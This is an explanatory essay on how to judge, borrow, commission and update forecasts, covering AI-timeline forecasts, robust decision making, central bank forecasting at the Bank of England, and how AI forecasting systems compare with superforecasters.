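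Even well-chosen questions may not settle a large disagreement quickly. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 0.12% chance would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 208 to reach 20%. That would take roughly four independent results, each four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few events before 2030 are likely to be that informative about 2100. Timelines are easier to test, because an early date usually implies visible progress within a year or two.

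The user should write down the questions before the answers are known. Afterwards, it is easy to remember the predictions that favour one side, and both Todd and *AI 2027* had some freedom to decide what to count.

### Success on similar questions

A forecaster with no record on the question itself may have one on a similar question, but accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks at Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly didn't. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, and he now says he was probably wrong to expect AI persuasion to shift people's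 political views.

*AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other. Nardo argues that technical forecasters did well because they took steady trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, but that there is no comparable trend for predicting how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

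This is one commentator's reading of two documents that share some authors, but it affects how the forecasts can be used. The AI Futures Project forecasts how fast AI could advance if nobody slows it down, so anyone who needs to know how fast it will advance also needs a forecast of whether governments or companies will intervene. The group's record gives little reason to trust its judgment on intervention, and until August its members hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for a slowdown.

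The same problem applies to AI forecasting systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that by late 2026 the best of them equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is unknown how far that success extends to other kinds of question, but about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. A system's record on questions that resolve within months is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the year human-level AI will arrive.

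### Changes of mind

Forecasters who explain why they changed their minds show what they treat as evidence. It helps to follow the same people over time. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* points out that an average can move just because different people are forecasting. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, says that within five years the average AGI forecast on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. Some of that change could reflect who joined the site, which 80,000 Hours suspects attracts people unusually interested in AI.

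The expert panel avoids this problem by asking the same members again. In 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with level 8 comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved towards the experts' view, which is modest evidence that the experts had been closer to the truth, unless both groups were reacting to the same headlines.

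Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published larger changes, moving their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. After the METR report, Lifland's median for a fully automated AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

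A user who can't measure a forecaster's past errors can still look at past revisions. In this case the dates have moved both earlier and later, which is a good sign. A forecaster who keeps moving a date the same way is probably reacting too slowly, since anyone who expects to revise their date next year should revise it now. But the dates have moved by one to three years within a few months, so it would be unwise to treat the November figures as accurate to within a year.

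In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks many people made their November changes too late, because AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also thinks some then went too far. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Planning for a range of dates

None of these substitutes is good enough to justify forecasting a single year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

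Ord's first reason for a broad range is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that their equals almost never see things more clearly than they do, although among equals that should happen about half the time. His second reason is that many forecasters known for a single date have broad ranges. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but he gave it only a 27% chance of happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

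A single date hides what matters to a planner. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implied

- a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term,
- 35% during the next,
- 13% during the one after that, and
- 24% later still.

A campaign that planned only for the most likely term would have been preparing for the wrong one in 65% of cases.

Ord warns that a minister who hears that many dates are credible may pick the most convenient one, and that a department may wait for the experts to agree, by which time only blunt measures will be left. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that take years to have an effect. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about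 one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value.

Someone can accept a broad range of possible arrival dates for AI and still work mainly on early arrival. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared for it, so each person's work may count for more. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and work aimed at it would do 5 units of good if AI arrives early, while work aimed at late arrival would do 1 unit if AI arrives late. The expected values are 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the work on early arrival is better, although late arrival is four times as likely. If the work on early arrival would do only 3 units of good, its expected value would be 0.6, and the work on late arrival would be better. Preparations for early arrival may also remain useful if AI comes late, while a project that needs ten years is no use if AI comes in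 two.

A more direct objection is that Ord's argument from disagreement is much weaker if one side has better evidence or has repeatedly been closer to the truth. The panels forecast slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, which is a reason to give late dates somewhat less weight. It doesn't justify dropping those dates, because the tournament gave no sign that near-term accuracy carries over to longer-term questions. The extent of disagreement is also hard to measure when many people have taken their dates from the same few sources.

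Even a broad range needs updating. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that expert-level AI would arrive by 2027, and in November his group's forecasts for the same milestone before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. But someone who had adopted the earlier range would already have had some plan for 2027. Thezvi advises rejecting any plan that assumes AI will not arrive in 2027, and any plan that has no fallback if AI does not arrive that year.

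### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They calculate how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. The planners then change the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analysts test it again. Water agencies have used this approach to find which combinations of drought, demand and lost supplies would make their plans fail.

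The same idea works on a small scale. Suppose an education ministry is preparing for AI that can do most office work. It could spend its budget on emergency support for people who lose their jobs, on training colleges that take years to open, or on a staged plan with a smaller support fund, one college and a yearly review. The table gives invented values for each plan if the AI arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2050. Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for that date.

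| Plan | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2032 | Arrival in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency support | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Training colleges | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Staged plan | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Whichever of the three dates is right, the staged plan scores within 3 points of the best plan, and it has the highest average score if the dates are equally likely. A ministry that planned for a single date would never choose it, because it isn't the best plan for any of them. A ministry that planned for the middle date would build the colleges and get nothing from them if AI arrived in 2028.

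The ministry can then work out which disagreements matter. If it splits the remaining probability equally between 2032 and 2050, the staged plan is best when the chance of arrival in 2028 is between 22% and 54%. The colleges are best below that range, and emergency support is best above it. So the ministry doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 30% or 45%. Someone who trusts the expert panel would choose the colleges, because the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of its version of the event by 2039.

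The AI Futures Project's figures of 35% to 65% are for a slightly earlier date. If the ministry used them for 2028, they would range from below the 54% threshold to above it, and which plan is best could depend on the condition attached to them. If the ministry accepts 65% but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent such an early arrival, the chance falls to about 46%, which is below the threshold, so the staged plan is best.

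Choosing the plan with the smallest regret gives an outlandish date as much weight as a probable one, so the result depends heavily on which dates the ministry includes. If it left out 2028, the colleges would have no regret at all. The ministry therefore still needs forecasts to judge which dates are credible, even if they come from people with no record on this question. A carefully argued case for 2028 is enough to put that date in the table, although it can't show exactly how much weight the date deserves.

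The staged plan also does well only if the ministry acts on its reviews. It should decide now which results would make it move money into emergency support, and choose signs that would appear early enough to act on. Rising unemployment among office workers would be convincing evidence, but by then the AI would already have arrived. A jump in the length of projects AI can complete unaided would be less conclusive, but it might leave the ministry a year or two to prepare.

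## When is it worth commissioning or building a forecast?

The education ministry can find several published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but probably nobody publishes a forecast of how many office workers in its region will apply for retraining. If the ministry needs that number, it has to commission a forecast or build one. It doesn't necessarily need to hire a team, because there are several options between copying a published figure and building a forecast from scratch.

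### Options between borrowing and building

A forecast from a panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch, a start-up with an AI forecasting system, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, although some of its competitors probably charge more.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Confidentiality | Typical failure |
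|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question on a public platform | Free, or the price of a prize | Days to weeks | None | Few people research the question |
| Hired panel | Can exceed $10,000 a question | A week or more | By contract, but every member sees the question | The panel lacks inside knowledge |
| AI forecasting system | From a few dollars | Minutes | Depends on the supplier | A precise answer to a badly worded question |
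| Adapted published model | Staff time | Days to months | Complete | The model's assumptions don't fit the new setting |
| In-house team | Salaries every year | Slow to set up, then quick | Complete | Nobody maintains the models |

Members of a forecasting platform usually gain as much from a quick guess on a trivial question as from a day's research on an important one. A question that needs specialist reading may therefore attract only a few dozen forecasts, most of them small adjustments to the existing average. Members also compete, so they have a reason to keep their best arguments private, and the user may get a number without an explanation. The question is also public, which matters if a company is asking whether a rival will close a factory.

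AI forecasting systems need precise questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave 7%. According to its explanation, the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. A user who read only the 7% would have missed this problem with the question.

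Confidentiality depends on where the AI system runs. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), which promotes the company's own product, describes a small forecasting model that customers can run in their own cloud, so they wouldn't have to send their questions to the company.

Adapting a published model can take only a few minutes. Suppose a national flu model predicts 10 hospital admissions per 10,000 people under 65 and 60 per 10,000 people over 65. If 20% of the country is over 65, the national rate is 20 per 10,000. A hospital group in a region where 30% are over 65 should expect 25 per 10,000, so if it planned for the national rate, it would have a fifth fewer beds than it needs. This adjustment fails if older people in the region differ from those elsewhere in some other way, for instance if far more of them have had the vaccine.

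### When should a user pay for a forecast?

Commissioning or building a forecast is most clearly worthwhile when nobody else forecasts the outcome in question, such as the effect of closing a particular shop. It can also be worthwhile when a company has relevant private information. A company that knows its largest customer is unhappy can share that with a panel under contract, but if it can't risk a leak, it has to build the forecast itself.

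A new forecast is worth more when a small change in the estimate could change the decision, but the decision also has to be able to wait. Suppose better information would be worth €60,000 to a shipping firm, and each week of delay would cost it €25,000 in lost bookings. A one-week panel that charges €10,000 would leave the firm €25,000 better off. A three-week study would lose it money even if the study were free, because the delay alone would cost €75,000.

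A firm has more reason to build its own forecasting team if it needs forecasts often. If a small team costs $300,000 a year and is as accurate as a panel that charges $10,000 a question, the team is cheaper once the firm needs more than 30 forecasts a year. A retailer that forecasts sales of 2,000 products every week needs far more than that.

The last reason to build is to compare one's own possible policies, which is the main reason central banks employ forecasters.

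### Why central banks forecast for themselves

A central bank could save a lot of money by averaging private inflation forecasts instead of making its own, but it would once have lost accuracy. A 2000 study by Christina and David Romer, described in Binder and Sekkel's *Central Bank Forecasting* (2023), found that the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation more accurately than private forecasters did. Later research generally confirmed that central banks had an advantage, though that advantage seems to have weakened over time. Abiry and colleagues report that the Bank of England's internal evaluation of its forecasts up to 2014 found that it had beaten private forecasters on growth and inflation at most horizons but had done worse on unemployment.

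The stronger reason is that a private forecast already includes a guess about what the central bank will do. Suppose private forecasters expect 2% inflation because they think the bank will raise its interest rate from 4% to 5%. A bank with a 2% target might conclude from their forecast that it doesn't need to act. If it then left the rate at 4%, inflation could reach 3%. The bank needs separate inflation forecasts for an interest rate of 4% and for one of 5%, and private forecasters seldom publish both.

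Relying on private forecasts could also make them useless. If a central bank always adjusted its interest rate until private forecasters predicted 2% inflation, forecasters who knew this could predict 2% without studying the economy, and the bank would learn nothing from their forecasts. Ben Bernanke, later chair of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Michael Woodford analysed this kind of policy in 1997. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank ultimately has to rely on its own model of the economy.

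The Bank of England asked Bernanke to review its forecasting after it had badly underestimated inflation. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) gives several reasons for a central bank to forecast. Interest rates affect the economy only after a delay, so officials need some view of the future, and they have to compare the likely results of different policies. Publishing a forecast also helps the public understand a decision and predict how the bank will respond to later events. When a forecast fails for reasons other than a surprise such as a war, officials can learn that they have misunderstood the economy. An institution that had taken only the number from someone else's forecast would find it harder to learn from the mistake.

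An organization with good forecasting staff still has to decide who has the final say. The Romers compared staff forecasts at the Federal Reserve with those of its policymakers from 1979 to 2001 and found that the policymakers added no useful information. Later studies were more favorable to policymakers. At the Bank of Canada, the policymakers' forecasts were more accurate than the staff's for inflation but not for growth. So a chief executive who overrules an in-house team may make its forecast better or worse, and needs to record both forecasts to find out which.

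### What Bernanke found at the Bank of England

Bernanke's team interviewed about 60 individuals and small groups and compared the Bank of England with six other central banks. The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate in recent years, but so had those of the other central banks and of outside forecasters in Britain. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, supply-chain disruption and rising energy prices. Replacing the Bank's forecasters with private ones would probably not have helped much.

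The most serious problem he found was with the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, and the main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff were so busy producing the next quarterly forecast that they had too little time to maintain the models, and years of makeshift repairs had made the system hard to use. As a result, they struggled to produce alternative scenarios, including forecasts under different interest rates. Comparing such scenarios is the best reason to pay for an in-house forecasting system, but the Bank couldn't easily do it with its own.

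Staff also tended to make each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one. This can hide a change in the economy, because each forecast keeps the assumptions of the last. Bernanke thought that staff judgment sometimes hid faults in the models, when it would have been better to investigate them.

The published forecast also assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, even when the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, disagreed with that path. The central forecast therefore didn't always show what the committee thought would happen. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank repair its tools first, give the central forecast less prominence and publish alternative scenarios beside it.

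### What the Bank has changed

The Bank of England has since improved COMPASS and started publishing technical papers on its models. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026, examines its errors much more broadly than the annual reviews it used to print. For this work, staff built software that handles about two million records of forecasts and data, and released it for free.

Some of the new tests examine the relationships behind the forecasts as well as their accuracy. For example, if inflation tends to exceed the Bank's forecast whenever the Bank expects wages to rise quickly, the Bank is probably giving wages too little weight. Bank staff had earlier found signs of this, and signs that the forecasts underestimated how quickly interest rates affect the economy. An error in the estimated effect of interest rates matters more to the committee than an ordinary forecast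 error, because it distorts the comparison between policies.

The Bank has also experimented with what it publishes. Taylor (2026) notes in *Central reservations* that the April 2026 report contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* has a central projection again, alongside scenarios and simulations of different policies. According to Continuum Economics' *BoE*, staff have also simulated what would happen if the committee chose the right policy for one scenario and a different one came true. The committee now plans to spend more time on how the outlook could differ.

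It is too soon to tell whether these changes have improved the Bank's decisions, and outsiders disagree about what it should do next. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise the reactions of people who follow the Bank closely, some of whom discussed whether the staff should own the forecast instead of the committee. A staff forecast would let outsiders see how far the committee departed from expert advice, and whether it was right to.

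A company considering hiring forecasters is more likely to repeat the Bank's mistake in maintaining its model than its mistake with inflation. A team that spends all its time on this month's numbers will eventually be running a model that nobody fully understands, so it also needs time to check and repair the model.

### How do AI systems compare with skilled forecasters?

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, no longer shows a clear human lead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one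 observed about 41% of the time. The other p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people had previously kept their lead. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute used statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a single old human result. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

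Metaculus ran a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and the leading AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts and scored the two teams against each other. A score of zero meant a tie, and a negative score meant the professionals did better. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from about −20 in the previous such tournament, in the second quarter of 2025.

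Individual AI systems did worse than the team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every one of them, although luck plays a large part in ranking so many individuals on 99 questions. The best single system scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten systems scored around −2. This gives users some reason to combine answers from several AI systems, which is affordable at a few dollars each. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also uses several systems, publishing forecasts from three of them beside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

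By September, AI systems had taken first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, open to both people and machines. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup tests forecasts over about four months, so it provides little evidence about longer-range forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

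### Leaked answers and weak questions

Developers often test an AI system on questions about past events. The test is misleading if the answers are in the system's training data or appear in its web search results, a problem known as contamination. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses one system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. An estimated 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information.

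Even that could matter, because the lead was only 0.003. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions, a score of 0.111 would improve by about 0.003, enough to explain the whole lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 questions about future events, but these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. As Epoch AI points out, ForecastBench avoids contamination by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

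Future events can still make poor test questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price. None did significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

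About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Scores on such questions differ little between good and mediocre forecasters. If the true probability is 97%, a forecaster who says 93% has an expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 97%.

This is a particular problem for anyone who wants a custom forecast, because there is usually no market price to show the system. ForecastBench ran its own basic AI models with and without the market price, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores about 50. They typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best commercial systems can search for evidence and probably do much better than these models, but a buyer should ask for results on questions that had no market price.

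### What cheap forecasts change

If an outside forecast costs $10,000, a company can afford one only for its largest decisions. The same money would buy 2,000 forecasts at $5 each. Forecasts could then be worth buying for many small decisions, and for questions that have only a slight chance of changing a large decision.

Building an AI system has become cheaper too. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system that won the summer cup, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. At $100 an hour for his time, the total would be about $17,000, less than the price of two panel forecasts. But there were hundreds of entrants, so the winner was probably lucky as well as good, and most people who spent the same amount would do worse.

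When forecasts are cheap, a firm has less reason to hire a team just because it has many questions. Cheap forecasts are less able to replace people who know about an unhappy customer or can estimate the effects of the firm's own plans. AI systems have been weaker on conditional questions, and nobody has shown that they can reliably distinguish a policy's effects from things that happen alongside it. Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to test this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a government. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the systems can do the same for a real policy.

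It makes sense to start with the cheapest option, which is to put a carefully worded question to two or three AI systems. The user can stop there if every answer is far from the threshold and the explanations seem sound. If the answers fall on both sides of the threshold, a panel or a study may be worth the money.

### If everyone borrows, who produces the forecasts?

Borrowing a forecast works only while somebody else does the research. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this limits how accurate market prices can be. If prices reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so traders would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect that information.

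A simplified version shows where this settles. Suppose research costs a trader $400, and a trader who does it earns $1,000 more than one who doesn't when almost nobody else has done it. The advantage shrinks as more traders do the research, because their trades move prices closer to the truth. If it falls in proportion, it is

$1,000 × (1 − s),

where s is the share of traders who do the research. When s is 60%, the advantage is $400 and only just covers the cost. Above 60%, researchers lose money and some of them stop. Below it, research pays and more people start. The other 40% rely on the price and do equally well, but they can do so only because the researchers exist.

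If AI cut the cost of research to $100, the share would rise to 90% and prices would become more accurate, though still not perfect. But an AI system that mostly repeats the market price isn't doing research. If such systems replaced the people who now look for evidence, prices could become less accurate.

Outside markets, the incentive to produce a forecast can be weaker still, because there may be no trading profit to pay for it. Suppose a flood study costs €200,000 and would be worth €20,000 to each of 40 warehouse owners along a river. Together they would gain €800,000, so the study is worthwhile, but no single owner would pay for it. Each would also prefer to let the others pay for the study and then read it for free.

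Governments solve this problem for weather forecasts by funding them with taxes. The warehouse owners could have their trade association charge each of them €5,000, or agree that nobody pays unless everyone signs up. A platform can offer prizes if someone funds them. Users as a group have a reason to pay for some of the forecasts they rely on, and for original evidence instead of another summary of the consensus. Borrowing a forecast can still be reasonable for a single company, since its own decision hardly affects the supply.

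### Keeping a borrowed forecast current

A borrowed forecast can stay in a plan long after the forecaster has abandoned it, but a short written record makes this less likely. Suppose a haulage firm with a variable-rate loan will switch to a fixed rate if the chance of the Bank of England's rate passing 4.5% by next summer exceeds 30%. An outside forecaster puts that chance at 20%.

1. **Record the source.** The firm should save the original forecast and its exact wording, and note any change it made to the number.
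2. **Record the dates.** It needs the date of the forecast, the date of the next update and a date after which it will stop using the number. A forecast published in August may rest on data from June.
3. **List the assumptions.** This one might assume that oil prices follow the path markets expect and that the government doesn't cut taxes.
4. **Write down the threshold and the action.** Here the threshold is 30%, the action is to fix the loan, and one named person is responsible for it.
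5. **Decide which news would trigger a review.** Moving from 20% to 30% means moving the odds from 1:4 to 3:7, so it takes evidence about 1.7 times as likely if the rate will pass 4.5% as if it won't. A jump in oil prices that is three times as likely would raise the chance to 43%. A slightly high inflation figure that is 1.2 times as likely would raise it only to 23%, but three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would bring it to just over 30%, so the firm should keep a running list of small surprises.
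6. **Check whether the forecaster already knew.** When a trigger occurs, the firm should first look for a revised forecast or ask for one. If it can't wait for the revision, it can adjust the old number itself, but only for news that the forecaster hadn't already taken into account.
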